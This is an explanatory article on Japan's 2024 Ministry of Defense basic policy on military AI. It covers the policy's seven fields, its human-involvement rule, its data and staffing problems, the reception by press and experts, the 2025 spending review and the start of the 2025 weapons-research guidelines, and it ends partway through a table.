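# Japan's 2024 Basic Policy on Military AI: Contents, Reception and Replacement

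## Why the ministry wrote an AI policy

The Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI is the first document in which Japan's Ministry of Defense set out how it and the armed forces would use artificial intelligence (AI). The ministry published it on 2 July 2024 as *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針*. In it, the ministry chose seven fields for AI, stated that AI only supports human judgment, and admitted that it was short of data and trained staff.

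The Basic Policy is a ministry document, not a law, and ranks below the National Defense Strategy, the December 2022 cabinet document that sets Japan's defense goals. The ministry compared the policy to a compass in a slide summary with the same Japanese title (2024). The comparison is fair because the policy gives projects a common direction but sets no penalty for those that don't follow it.

Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), have ground, maritime and air branches. They operate under the exclusively defense-oriented policy (*senshu boei*), which allows Japan to use force only after an attack and only to the minimum needed for self-defense. The government reaffirmed that principle in the *National Defense Strategy* (2022), and the AI policy does not change it.

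### Fewer recruits and new ways of fighting

The ministry justified the policy by two pressures, a population that is shrinking and ageing, and a change in how wars are fought.

The SDF had too few people well before 2024. In *自衛官の人事・給与制度の概要* (2023), a briefing for a panel of experts, the ministry gave an authorised strength of about 247,000 and counted 230,754 people serving at the end of March 2022. By the end of December 2023 the number had dropped to 224,432, according to a table on disciplinary cases from Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024). The SDF had lost some 6,300 people in 21 months, and about one post in eleven was empty.

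Recruitment was worse. The SDF took in 9,959 people in fiscal 2023 against a target of 19,598, the website Nippon.com reported in *Japan's Self-Defense Force Recruitment Falls Far Short of 2023 Target*. That was 51% of the target, a record low, down from 66% the year before. Part of the drop came from a higher target. Intake fell by almost 1,800, which implies a fiscal 2022 target of roughly 17,800, and the 2023 intake would have been about 56% of that.

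Senior people in the ministry did not expect recruitment to recover. On 1 July 2024, the SDF's seventieth anniversary and the day before the AI policy came out, an officer told Jiji Press that the shortage of people would be the "biggest enemy" from now on (*新組織、新装備で任務多様化 「人手不足」高まる懸念*). Four days later Minoru Kihara, then defense minister, announced a new committee on personnel and said that recruitment had deteriorated and that he expected the trend to continue (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara*, 2024).

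AI was only one of the proposed remedies. The *Defense Buildup Program* (2022), the spending plan that accompanies the strategy, reported "no prospect of an increase in the number of recruits" and proposed a later retirement age, more women in uniform, more use of reservists and better living quarters, along with automation. The Basic Policy does not estimate how many posts AI might save, so it is hard to tell how much AI could add. The ministry hoped that AI would take over repetitive office work and help with jobs that depend on the judgment of experienced personnel. But the ministry had few of the people needed to prepare data for AI and maintain the systems.

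The second pressure comes from the National Defense Strategy, which describes wars that combine massed missile strikes, disinformation, drones, and attacks through space, computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. The strategy calls the ability to respond to such wars a major challenge in building future defense capabilities. The government also expected combat to become faster and more complex, giving the advantage to the side whose commanders decide sooner and more accurately.

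Radars, satellites and aircraft are producing more data, at a rate the ministry describes as geometric, while fewer people are available to look at it.

### From the 2022 strategy to the 2024 policy

Before 2024, the government had already tied AI to two of the seven capabilities it wanted to strengthen in the strategy. One was defense with unmanned assets, the ministry's term for drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land, on water and under water. The government thought that these, combined with AI and crewed equipment, could be a "game-changer", and wanted the SDF to be able to use AI to control several at once within about ten years. The other was command and control, the process and systems commanders use to understand a situation, make decisions and direct forces. The government planned to strengthen networks with AI and to use AI as much as possible to gather and analyse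 information, also within about ten years.

The Defense Buildup Program turned some of this into projects. It provided for software that automatically collects and analyses public information, checks whether other countries' claims are true, and forecasts the security situation. It also provided for research into AI that analyses possible courses of action for commanders in fast and complicated fighting. The program listed AI among the areas for quick deployment, with new equipment due in service within five years.

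Some work had started earlier still. The ministry's *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), its later guidelines on AI in weapons research, lists research on a long-endurance underwater vehicle as starting in fiscal 2019 and research on putting AI aboard drones as starting in fiscal 2022. Research on a crewless surface vessel for combat support began in fiscal 2024. By July 2024, the ministry was also using or developing AI for translation, cybersecurity, supply, maintenance, and finding and identifying targets.

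These projects lacked a common plan. According to a budget review sheet, *ＡＩ導入推進*, the ministry had bought outside advice on AI since fiscal 2020 and consulted such advisers before drawing up the policy. On 8 April 2024 it also asked companies for information on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in *防衛省・自衛隊におけるＡＩ活用検討に係る情報提供の依頼について* (2024). It wanted to know about costs, security, ways of adapting a model to particular military or office tasks, and problems that others had met. Only firms that had worked on the ministry's information systems could reply. Their answers were due on 14 June, so the ministry was still gathering basic information on generative AI less than three weeks before it published a policy that covers it.

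The ministry also cited foreign programmes to support its case. Under an American one, ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution), the United States was looking at using AI in command and control to combine data from many systems and support decisions. The ministry wrote that China was reportedly strengthening AI-enabled unmanned assets as part of an effort to make its forces "intelligent". The government's 2022 strategy had stated the point about China more firmly, without "reportedly". Neither document contains evidence of how well any of these systems worked. The examples show that other countries were trying to use military AI, which is enough to explain the ministry's worry about falling behind, but they give little indication of what AI would do for Japan.

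### What Japan had already said abroad

Japan had also taken public positions on military AI, and the ministry had to keep its policy consistent with them. In the best known, Japan declared that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that can kill without human involvement. The ministry repeated this in the Basic Policy.

The wording covers only weapons wholly beyond human involvement, so it does not rule out a weapon that does a great deal by itself as long as a person has some part in its use. It is also a statement of intention, which a later government could change. In a separate, broader passage, the ministry wrote that humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those that use new technology, and that it would not develop or introduce equipment whose use international or domestic law forbids. Government experts have discussed rules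 for autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms.

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted REAIM, a summit on responsible AI in the military domain. Japan was among more than 60 countries that backed its declaration, which affirms that armed forces should adopt AI responsibly and in line with international law. In November 2023 Japan joined 45 other states in supporting the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. This second text is more practical and sets out measures for states developing, deploying and using military AI, such as monitoring a system to check that its safety functions have not degraded.

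Neither declaration is a treaty, and neither specifies what engineers should test or when officials should stop a project. The ministry acknowledged this gap and promised its own guidelines for research and development, which it released in June 2025.

### What counts as AI

The ministry acknowledged that AI has no settled definition. The term can cover rule-based programs, which follow instructions that people wrote in advance, but the policy is about machine learning, including generative AI. In machine learning, a computer finds rules or patterns in large amounts of numbers, text, images or sound. The ministry chose this focus because machine learning can do more complex work than rule-based programs but brings problems that they did not have, such as bias from lopsided training data and a constant need to maintain that data.

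The policy mainly concerns systems that learned from data, whether or not they act without a person. That includes a translation program that learned from examples, but it would not include a defensive gun that fires automatically by hand-written rules.

A machine-learning system, as the ministry described it, finds regularities in data, applies them to the problem at hand and puts out what appears to be the right answer. The ministry sorted what such systems do into five functions:

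- Classification puts an input into a category, for example deciding whether a radar image shows a warship or a fishing boat.
- Anomaly detection picks out whatever departs from the usual pattern, such as odd traffic on a network.
- Regression predicts a number on a continuous scale. The ministry's own example is a forecast of a product's sales from the season, the temperature and the weather.
- Language processing handles human language, as in translation.
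- Optimising actions means finding the course of action with the highest total reward over time. The method is reinforcement learning: the computer tries things out in some environment, earns a reward for good moves and gradually learns which behaviour pays off in the long run.

The ministry said it sorted AI this way for convenience, and the sorting is rough. The definition covers generative AI, but the list does not include it as a separate function. Programs that write text fit under language processing, while those that make images have no obvious place.

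The ministry acknowledged that AI trained on past data does poorly in situations without precedent. AI also loses accuracy when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on, a problem engineers call domain shift. And it cannot survey everything around a person and work out what the problem is. The ministry therefore set a rule that people should identify a problem first and only then ask whether AI would help, and it warned against adopting AI for its own sake.

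### Which tasks are suitable

The ministry drew on these functions and limits to set four conditions for a task that suits AI. People must be able to identify the problem. A right answer, or what looks like one, must exist. One of the five functions must be able to solve the problem. Enough training data of sufficient quality must be available. In a footnote, the ministry relaxed the last condition for reinforcement learning, because the computer produces the data through its own trial and error.

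Forecasting how many pumps for a patrol aircraft to stock over the next three months is a good task for AI by the ministry's four conditions, at least in peacetime. The problem is known, since the government had committed in the Defense Buildup Program to having no equipment idle for lack of parts by fiscal 2027. A right answer exists, because after three months the staff will know how many pumps the squadrons used. Regression is the natural function. Years of supply and repair records should be enough data for parts that wear out often, but are less adequate for a part that fails once in a decade. In a war the aircraft would fly far more and under fire, and a forecast built on peacetime records could fail just when the squadrons needed it most. Applying the four conditions will not reveal this problem, called domain shift, unless someone asks what circumstances the data represent.

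A commander's choice between two plans of attack is a much harder case. Nobody can replay the battle to see whether the other plan would have gone better, so it is doubtful that a right answer exists in a form a computer could learn from. Records of real combat are also scarce, especially for a force like the SDF. Reinforcement learning can get around the lack of records, since a program can fight thousands of simulated battles. But someone still has to define a right answer by deciding what to reward in the simulation, such as how to weigh lost ships against lost time, and the program will be only as good as that decision and the simulation itself. The ministry's phrase "what seems to be" a right answer leaves room for such uses, and command and control is among its seven fields.

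### What the document was for

The ministry, which had been approving AI projects one by one, gave three purposes for publishing a policy. The first was to make projects consistent with one another and help the three branches share data and skilled people, both of which were scarce. The second was to explain the ministry's work to the public and other governments, to win understanding at home and ease cooperation with defense ministries abroad. The third was to show companies and research institutes what the ministry wanted, so that they could plan to work with it. This last purpose is particularly important in Japan, where many universities have kept their distance from military research since 1945.

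The text has three parts, which the slide summary labels ends, ways and means. Part 1 gives the background and purposes. Part 2 covers what AI can and cannot do, the seven fields and how to handle risks. Part 3 gives the most detail on practical work: data, staff, research on equipment, and cooperation with universities and other countries.

Kihara presented the policy on the day it came out, together with a strategy for recruiting and training cyber staff. In the transcript, also titled *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024), he gave the same reasons as the policy. He cited cyberattacks, AI that helps commanders make decisions, the falling population and the need to use people efficiently. He said AI and cyber technologies had the potential to overcome these challenges. He considered the two documents valuable because they set out the ministry's overall position, and he intended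 to use them to build closer ties with the private sector and other countries.

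## What the 2024 policy says: seven uses, human involvement, data and staff

Many tasks could meet the four conditions set by Japan's Ministry of Defense. To choose its seven fields, the ministry also considered foreign examples, the 2022 strategy documents and its own projects. Its projects probably influenced the choice most, because the fields match almost one for one the seven kinds of work in which, early in the policy, the ministry said it was already promoting AI. The ministry did not rank the fields, so companies could learn from the list where it was already active, but not where it expected the largest gains.

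### The seven fields

| Field | What the AI takes in | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target detection and identification | Radar tracks, satellite and aerial images | Detected objects and their likely identity | Sensor operators and image analysts |
| Intelligence collection and analysis | Internet and social media content, radio signals, images | Sorted and assessed information | Intelligence analysts |
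| Command and control | Analyses and estimates from surveillance and intelligence | Proposed courses of action, help with targeting | The commander |
| Logistics | Supply records, data on faulty parts | Forecasts of demand and repairs, transport plans | Supply, maintenance and transport staff |
| Unmanned assets | The vehicle's sensor data and orders | Control of the vehicle and decisions about what it does | The vehicle, alone or alongside crewed equipment |
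| Cybersecurity | Activity on networks and computers | Warnings of suspicious behaviour | Cyber defence staff |
| Administration | Documents and other office material | Translations and other routine work | Office staff |

The ministry described each field in only a sentence or two and named only one user, the commander. The other users in the table, the inputs for unmanned assets, and most of the details for cybersecurity and administration are inferences about what is most likely.

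Target detection, which people used to do manually, is the simplest case. Japan's Ministry of Defense wanted some of the AI to run at the edge of the network, near the sensor, so that a radar or drone could process its own data. In an earlier account of its research, the ministry had described AI that reads radar images. Reading them takes practice, so the ministry expected automation to reduce units' workload.

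In cybersecurity, AI would look for programs or users that behave oddly, and the SDF would get better at protecting AI itself, since attackers can target a model or its training data. In administration, the ministry hoped AI would free people for work that AI does badly, such as creating something new or sensing how others feel, and for work that needs complicated reasoning.

The ministry also wanted staff to try AI outside these seven fields if it might solve a problem there. The policy already includes one such use, in simulations for "mission engineering", a method of breaking a mission into tasks and working out which systems each task needs.

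### From a sensor to a commander

The ministry used cross-domain operations as an example of how the fields might fit together. In these operations, forces combine their capabilities in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum with those on land, at sea and in the air. The equipment of all three branches would share one network, and sensors would send what they detected over it as digital data. AI that processes images and sound could then classify the detections, and another AI tool could propose a course of action. The commander would decide what to do. Units from all three branches would act under a single command.

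The ministry's example is general, but a hypothetical case shows how an error in one program can affect the advice of the next. Suppose an aircraft photographs a ship while a submarine records the ship's engine noise. The first program labels the ship a frigate, and the second proposes keeping Japanese vessels out of range of a frigate's missiles. If the ship is really a tanker, the commander receives a plan that would be sensible for a frigate, and is unlikely to notice the mistake unless the screen also shows how uncertain the label was.

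Engineers can design AI systems to show how certain their estimates are. A 2023 research poster on air combat from Japan's Ministry of Defense described a program that learns from many labelled examples to estimate whether an enemy aircraft is firing. It gives a probability, 80% in the poster's example, instead of a plain yes or no. The Basic Policy does not require anything similar for a commander's display. It does advise keeping logs, as far as is reasonable, of what an AI system received, what it produced and why. These logs help investigators after a mistake, but a commander needs to know how uncertain an estimate is before acting on it.

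### Human involvement

The ministry wrote that AI's role is to "support human judgment" and that anyone using it needs to ensure human involvement (*ningen no kan'yo*). It took the idea from two documents written for civilian use.

The older one is *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), a set of principles by the Japanese government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The ministry borrowed its description of AI as an advanced tool that assists people. It also borrowed the next point, that "people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it", as the government's English version, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, puts it. It left out the sentence that follows, in which the council wrote that those who develop, supply and use AI should share responsibility for the results, in a way that fits the problem. The council put off the question of weapons, listing lethal autonomous weapons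 in a footnote among several concerns from a European draft that Japan might need to consider in future.

The second document is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), non-binding guidance from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It advises organisations to consider "timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". This advice, which was not written for military targeting or battle planning, comes under the heading of fairness and is meant to prevent unfair results, for example when a bank uses AI to judge loan applications.

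When the defense ministry quoted this line beside its own rule, it left out the word about timing. The word appears in a longer extract a few pages later, so the ministry may have just been shortening the quotation. It made the advice firmer by writing that human involvement is necessary, whereas the civilian ministries had asked organisations to consider human intervention.

The rule on human involvement is still vague because the text does not specify how much a person must do, when they must do it, or who is responsible for the result. A commander would count as involved whether they studied a proposal for an hour or approved it in two seconds, and an engineer who set a drone's limits months earlier might count too. Japan's position on fully autonomous lethal weapons does little to narrow the rule, since it excludes only weapons with no human involvement at all. The following year, Japan's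 Ministry of Defense (2025) made "human responsibility" a requirement in its guidelines for weapons research.

Two other passages in the policy are somewhat stricter. In one, the ministry promised to develop AI that people can control. In the other, a footnote on training, it wrote that AI sometimes makes things up, so a person has to make the final decision. The footnote is much clearer than the main rule, but the ministry offered it as an example of what ordinary users should know about AI and never applied it to the seven fields one by one.

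The unmanned assets entry is the hardest to reconcile with the rule that AI only supports human judgment. The ministry wanted AI to handle both the control of a vehicle and *kodo handan*, judgment about what the vehicle does. It used the same word, *handan*, for the human judgment in the rule, so the entry, taken literally, has AI exercising judgment itself.

One reasonable way to reconcile the two is for a person to choose the mission and set its limits, while AI makes the smaller decisions along the way, such as how to avoid a storm. This reading fits the air combat poster, in which Japan's Ministry of Defense described AI both as a co-pilot that helps a pilot decide and as a wingman that acts autonomously under the command of a pilot or operator. But the policy does not define which decisions are small and which need a person. Choosing which of two radar sites to approach first is harder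 to classify than avoiding a storm, especially if the aircraft is armed.

### Automation bias

Even a person with full authority over a system may add little if they simply accept its proposals. This is automation bias, which the two civilian ministries defined as excessive trust in, or dependence on, automated systems when people make judgments and decisions. They advised organisations to take countermeasures, and the defense ministry copied the definition and the advice into its policy without saying what the countermeasures should be.

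This matters most in command and control, because the ministry wanted AI there to help commanders decide sooner. A commander who carefully checks every AI proposal will lose some of the time saved, and the ministry did not discuss this trade-off. The basic training it planned would help somewhat, since people who know that AI makes mistakes have a reason to doubt it, but they would still need time to look at the evidence and perhaps a second source of information.

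More specific civilian guidance was available in an appendix to the business guidelines, where Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed situations in which a person should step in. One is when statistical prediction is difficult because the future is very uncertain. Another is when a decision seriously affects particular people or groups and they need a convincing reason for it. These too come from a discussion of fairness, but a proposed attack would fit both. The defense ministry could have adapted the list into a rule about when a commander has to do more than approve.

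### Risk and generative AI

The ministry's wider approach to risk also comes from the business guidelines. It named three risks: AI makes some errors, it can pick up bias from lopsided data, and people can misuse it. It then reproduced several pages of extracts from the guidelines on human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and innovation. These include advice that systems should keep performing under varied conditions and that organisations should prepare a response in case something goes wrong.

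The ministry acknowledged that it could not apply all of this to defense, and chose the parts it considered important. The civilian ministries' original safety section opens with the rule that organisations should avoid damage to people's "lives, bodies, minds, and properties". The defense ministry left that rule out, presumably because a missile could not comply with it. The omission makes sense, but the extracts on safety have no military rule in its place about whom AI may put in danger. International humanitarian law covers part of this, and the ministry left the rest to the equipment guidelines it had promised.

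The extracts in the 2024 policy can also fall out of date. They come from the first version of the civilian ministries' guidelines. The ministries keep updating these and published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reported.

The ministry expected generative AI to speed up office work. It also noted that people put questions to these tools in ordinary sentences, and that a system may learn from whatever they type. A staff officer who pasted in a sensitive document could therefore lose control of it. The ministry planned to introduce generative AI while reducing the risks as far as possible, let staff learn by using it, and deal with problems as they appeared.

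In the same passage, the ministry also wrote that it would keep risk at an acceptable level while getting the most benefit. This is a looser standard than reducing risk as far as possible. The ministry did not define "acceptable" or list approved tools or forbidden kinds of information. The only benefit it mentioned was for office work, but it did not limit generative AI to that use, so the text does not rule out a program that drafts plans for a commander.

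### Data in separate systems and on paper

The defense ministry was franker about data, quoting harsh passages from the government's 2021 data strategy that blamed slow progress on poor data skills across Japanese society and on officials who did not value data enough. The ministry wrote that the same problems applied to it. It did not start building the data systems that AI needs until fiscal 2023, and before then it had not organised itself properly to use data.

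The ministry's size was part of the problem. The ground, maritime and air branches, the equipment agency and other bodies had each built their own information systems, so a record in one was not necessarily usable in another. Some work was still done on paper, so computers could not learn from it. Japan also had very little military data compared with what civilian companies can collect, and the SDF had no records of large battles because it had not fought any.

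The ministry wrote that its first task was to get every member of the SDF to think of data as a strategic asset. This might include moving some paper-based work to computers. The ministry also needed to find out what data it had, so staff would take stock of their data, tag each item when they created it and describe its contents in a catalogue. The ministry would then identify which data the branches needed to share and set common formats for them.

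Next, the Joint Staff and the three branches would move their main information systems to a shared cloud, each when its existing system was due for replacement. This would avoid discarding working equipment, but the move would not be complete until the last system was replaced. The ministry saw the move as a good chance to standardise data. It also wanted clear rules on who could see which data, and protection against outsiders altering it.

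The ministry would use the cloud to keep retraining its AI, which loses accuracy when conditions differ from its training data. For example, as units use a program that identifies ships, new images accumulate. Specialists would analyse the images, label the ships, retrain the program and send the updated version back to the units. The program could then learn to recognise a new class of frigate launched by a neighbouring navy.

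It cannot do so until someone has collected and labelled enough pictures, and by then it may have misidentified the frigate several times. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggested, in the appendix to the business guidelines, setting an accuracy standard in advance and retraining a system whenever it falls below that standard. The Basic Policy includes the cycle but does not set a standard that would trigger retraining, so it does not specify when a unit should stop relying on an outdated program.

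Where data did not yet exist, Japan's Ministry of Defense suggested holding exercises specifically to collect them. It also wanted basic research into AI that learns from few examples or generates its own training data within given rules. In the longer term, it thought simulations in a "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of the real world, might supply data on large-scale operations.

Exercises are a good source of data on some things, such as how Japanese aircraft sound to Japanese sensors or how long a convoy takes to cross a damaged bridge. They are a weaker source on how an enemy would behave, because the people playing the enemy are Japanese and are not under real attack. Simulations have a similar problem, since their designers have to guess at this behavior.

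The ministry wrote that it needed an "engine" to push this work across its organisations, as it did not expect staff to do it voluntarily. It gave the job to the director-general of the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning, who already oversaw the ministry's computerisation under a 2011 directive and would in effect become its chief data officer. An office in the same bureau would plan measures for the whole ministry, and the team responsible for each information system would carry them out. Using an existing official saved time, but it added data to the duties of someone who already ran a large bureau.

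### Three kinds of specialist

The ministry wanted three kinds of AI specialist. Data staff prepare the data for a particular job. AI engineers test models and adapt them, for example by further training. Project leaders run an AI project from the first plan to the final evaluation. Everyone else who uses AI, from commanders and planners to supply clerks, needs to understand the basics.

The policy matched courses to these roles. Ordinary users could take a basic AI course from the bureau's cyber division, or introductory data science courses from the government's Statistics Bureau. Data staff and engineers would go on to intermediate and practical courses and learn programming languages such as Python, partly so that they could talk to outside specialists on more equal terms. Project leaders would take the practical course and learn on the job by maintaining their unit's AI systems.

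The ministry hoped that leaders who moved to a new unit would take good methods with them and so spread knowledge through the SDF. But it observed that AI systems differ between units and that people have to pass on their skills through practical work. A unit that loses its only experienced leader may be worse off for a while, even if the SDF as a whole gains.

The ministry wrote that it was unrealistic for SDF personnel to do all the AI work themselves. Since fiscal 2021, it had hired people from the private sector as "AI and data analysts" to give expert advice and teach its staff. It planned to hire more, and to keep relying on private firms and research institutes, because most advances in AI come from the private sector. The policy does not discuss whether the ministry could compete with private employers on pay.

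The plan for people and data has no budget or deadlines, and Japan's Ministry of Defense did not estimate how many specialists it had or how many more it needed. For fiscal 2025, the ministry budgeted about ¥118 million for its AI adoption project, which covers outside advisers and staff training. It pays for AI in drones, radars and other equipment separately. In the spending review that lists the project's budget, the ministry also asked whether the project's measures of success were suitable. The 2024 policy has no starting figure from which to measure progress, so it offers little help with that question.

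## First reactions and the 2025 rules for weapons research

Press reports in July 2024 concentrated on why the ministry wanted AI. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan's Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024) opened with the falling birth rate and the burden on SDF personnel, then singled out target detection from the policy's seven fields. Asian Military Review's *The Ministry of Defense sets its first AI policy*, an article from the trade site NSBT Japan, took a similar approach. Both mentioned American and Chinese work on military AI and repeated the ministry's warning that it stood at a crossroads and could become an inefficient, old-fashioned organisation. Abroad, *Japan's defense ministry releases first AI policy to tackle shrinking population*, from the German technology site The Decoder, also led with the staff shortage and competition with China and the United States.

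All three also reported that AI makes errors and can be biased, and that the ministry wanted to ensure human involvement. The Yomiuri Shimbun and The Decoder added that Japan did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Decoder also wrote that humans "must always remain in control", which is firmer than the ministry's vague rule.

None of the three mentioned that the ministry had admitted it was short of usable data and still kept some records on paper. This was a large omission, because these problems probably have more effect than foreign competition on how soon AI can reduce workloads.

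### Expert assessments

Writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Abhishek Sharma (2024) welcomed the policy in *Japan's AI defence policy* but doubted that Japan could carry it out quickly. Sharma blamed slow adoption on a cultural resistance dating from the Second World War, after which civilians and academics chose not to work with the military. Large companies, in Sharma's account, still feared that helping with military AI would hurt their image. Sharma argued that the policy's success would depend on how fast the armed forces adopted civilian technology and whether officials could handle the regulatory and security questions.

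The ministry agreed with part of this diagnosis, since it wrote the policy partly to attract companies and research institutes. It had also created an equipment agency in 2015, which Sharma credited with funding AI adoption and making it easier. But Sharma named no company that had refused military work, so it is hard to judge how common such refusals are.

Sharma's budget figure is also doubtful. The article put expected spending on defense AI at ¥200 billion in fiscal 2024, double the year before. A document from Japan's Ministry of Defense, containing outside reviewers' comments on its spending, gives ¥90.6 billion for fiscal 2023 and ¥85.0 billion for fiscal 2024, a fall of about 6%. Sharma may have used a broader definition of AI spending, but the article does not give one.

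Sharma also expected AI to be used much less in sensitive areas than in administration and logistics, with people present throughout the chain of command. The policy only weakly supports this forecast, because it lists seven fields without ranking them, including command and control and target detection.

Haruka Tomida, a ministry official writing in her own name, assessed the policy more favourably in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan*, published in February 2025 by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. She accepted that Japan looked slow beside the United States, Britain and France, which had issued their policies several years earlier, but argued that the document was a logical next step after years of research and would speed up existing projects. She wrote that naming seven fields would make the ministry more predictable and encourage companies to take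 part. She also praised the policy's attention to data and staff.

Her evidence was mostly a list of plans and projects under way, which shows activity but not results. She did point out a risk the press had missed, that the shared cloud AI needs could give hackers new weaknesses to exploit. Tomida took the cyber workforce strategy, released the same day, as a sign that the ministry meant to deal with AI and cybersecurity together.

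Tomida thought that a "human-in-the-loop" approach could ease unnecessary public concern. The phrase normally means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. The policy contains no such general requirement, so her description makes it sound stricter than it is.

An April 2025 essay from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which did not mention the policy by name, argued for military AI that works with American systems. It recalled NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, when gaps between American and other allied forces hampered joint operations, and warned that AI could open similar gaps. In its policy, the ministry had promised to cooperate with other countries but had not set a standard for connecting Japanese and American AI.

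Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, shared the ministry's fear of falling behind but went further than its position that AI only supports human judgment. In *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (2025), his slides for a September 2025 conference, he argued that AI surpasses people at analysis, inference and judgment, that others would use it, and that Japan basically should too. His reservations were that current systems make things up and that attackers can slip hidden instructions into what they read.

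Searches covering July 2024 to December 2025 found no newspaper editorial, civil group statement or article by a Japanese scholar attacking the policy. They also found no Diet exchange in which a speaker named the policy or asked about its rule on human involvement. A full search of the newspapers and official minutes might still find examples. Tomida wrote that Diet members had debated AI-enabled weapons well in the last regular session, but that session ended before the ministry published the policy.

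### The 2025 spending review

On 20 June 2025, eleven outside reviewers publicly questioned officials about the Ministry of Defense's AI adoption project, which pays for the expert advice and training planned in the policy. According to the ministry, the panel included professors, a lawyer, an accountant and a securities executive.

The project's fiscal 2025 budget was about ¥118 million, far less than the ¥54.7 billion that Japan's Ministry of Defense planned to spend on AI that year. According to the ministry's minutes, Keio professor Yukiko Ito explained at the meeting that the panel had chosen the project to start a discussion of the larger sum.

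Japan's Ministry of Defense asked the reviewers how it should adopt AI given the risks, how it should find and train people who understand AI, and whether its measures of activity and success were suitable.

The table gives these measures, with each year's target in brackets. The figures come from a spending sheet by Japan's Ministry of Defense, *2025年度行政事業レビューシート ＡＩ導入推進に関する経費* (2025).

| Measure | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
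|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of outside advice | 17 (12) | 17 (12) | 42 (25) |
| AI projects carried out | 30 (30) | 40 (49) | 40 (39) |
| People trained | 230 (230) | 322 (230) | 382 (230) |
| Trainees whose knowledge or skills improved | 83.4% (80%) | 61.4% (80%) | 75.8% (80%) |

The number of AI projects did not rise in the year the policy came out, and the ministry planned only 40 for fiscal 2025. This does not support Tomida's forecast of faster progress, although a count of projects is a crude test because their sizes may differ greatly. The training results are better than the percentages suggest. If the questionnaire covered everyone, about 290 people improved in fiscal 2024, compared with 192 two years earlier.

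Several reviewers objected to counting projects at all. Seiko Shirasaka, another Keio professor, warned that officials could always raise the number by adding useless ones. Shin Ito, of the think tank Koso Nippon, doubted that the advice had led to the projects, and suspected that the ministry had already planned them and asked for advice along the way. When asked for its best examples, the ministry mentioned help with a checklist for managing equipment research, ideas for AI functions on drones, and methods for testing AI. The offices running each project, not the advisers, had to try out the ideas on real data.

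The head of the ministry's cyber division admitted that its measures were still trial and error. The ministry had worked out which skills and qualifications each cyber post required, and it hoped to do the same for AI posts. He said it could measure some benefits of office AI, such as time saved in drafting answers for the Diet, but he knew of no good way to measure how much AI improves command or fighting.

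Mana Nakazora, the securities executive, asked whether the project was meant to produce experts or to raise the general level. The ministry said it was meant to do both. She replied that the budget reminded her of a private company's training costs.

The spending sheet from Japan's Ministry of Defense supports her doubt about training. In fiscal 2024 the ministry spent ¥83.2 million on the project, about ¥80.6 million of it on outside advice and information services and only ¥2.6 million on courses. If all 382 trainees took those courses, the cost was under ¥7,000 per person, which may be enough for an introduction but not for training an engineer. A larger budget alone might not have helped, because the ministry had spent only about two-thirds of its allocation in each of the previous three years.

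Two suppliers, Mitsubishi Research Institute and Gartner Japan, provided nearly all the advice, and neither faced a rival bidder. The lack of competition might reflect the reluctance Sharma described, the terms of the contract, or both. Ryoko Kawasawa, a reviewer who runs a policy research company, asked whether demanding specifications had left only one qualified firm, and whether outsiders on a one-year contract could know enough about defense to give advanced advice.

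The panel gave no grade. In its final comments, which Japan's Ministry of Defense published, it found the project too small to both train specialists and raise general knowledge, and said it could not see the ministry's overall goal. It asked the ministry to show, as far as possible, what its much larger AI spending had done to save labour and improve work. It also wanted the ministry to evaluate trial uses properly and give more attention to information security.

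The panel wanted more AI. One comment predicted that AI's errors would gradually decline and urged the ministry to build AI into systems for military operations. Another warned against civilian rules that might hold back defense too much. No reviewer asked how a commander would keep control of a weapon.

### How the 2025 Guidelines work

The ministry had addressed that question two weeks earlier in its Guidelines on Responsible Application of AI in the Research and Development of Defense Equipment. Defense minister Gen Nakatani said in the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025) that the guidelines were meant to help the ministry manage risk across its research programmes and to let companies know what to expect. The second aim addresses one of Tomida's hopes, that guidelines would make it easier for firms to take part.

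The 2025 Guidelines apply to the people who plan and run research projects, from the first concept to the end of development. They use the Basic Policy's definition of AI and, in principle, apply to projects that build a prototype.

At the start of a project, officials classify the equipment by checking whether the AI's output affects any function in the same system that has destructive power. If it does not, the equipment is low-risk, and the project team checks its own work against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, without a legal or technical review.

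If the output affects a destructive function, the project needs a legal and policy review before it can begin. The reviewers sit on a ministry body that makes overall decisions about AI equipment, and they must include legal experts or specialist legal offices. They examine the planned functions and how the SDF expects to use them.

On the legal side, the reviewers consider whether the equipment could avoid unnecessary suffering and attack only military targets. The concept must include ways to prevent attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain, and allow precautions from the choice of target to the attack itself. They also check compliance with other international law and Japanese law. On the policy side, they ask whether an appropriate level of human judgment is present and whether the weapon would operate within a responsible human chain of command.

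If the reviewers find the concept unfit, the ministry cancels the project. If they approve it, the ministry classes the equipment as high-risk and sends it to a technical review. The "high-risk" label therefore applies only to weapons that the ministry has agreed to develop under closer supervision.

AI specialists inside the ministry carry out the technical review and consult outside experts when necessary. They do so at several points, including before the project starts, before approval of the design, before testing and before operational use. Japan's Ministry of Defense set seven requirements:

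| Requirement | What the reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Operators can step in at a suitable time and to a suitable degree, and have clear duties |
| Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much and correct faults |
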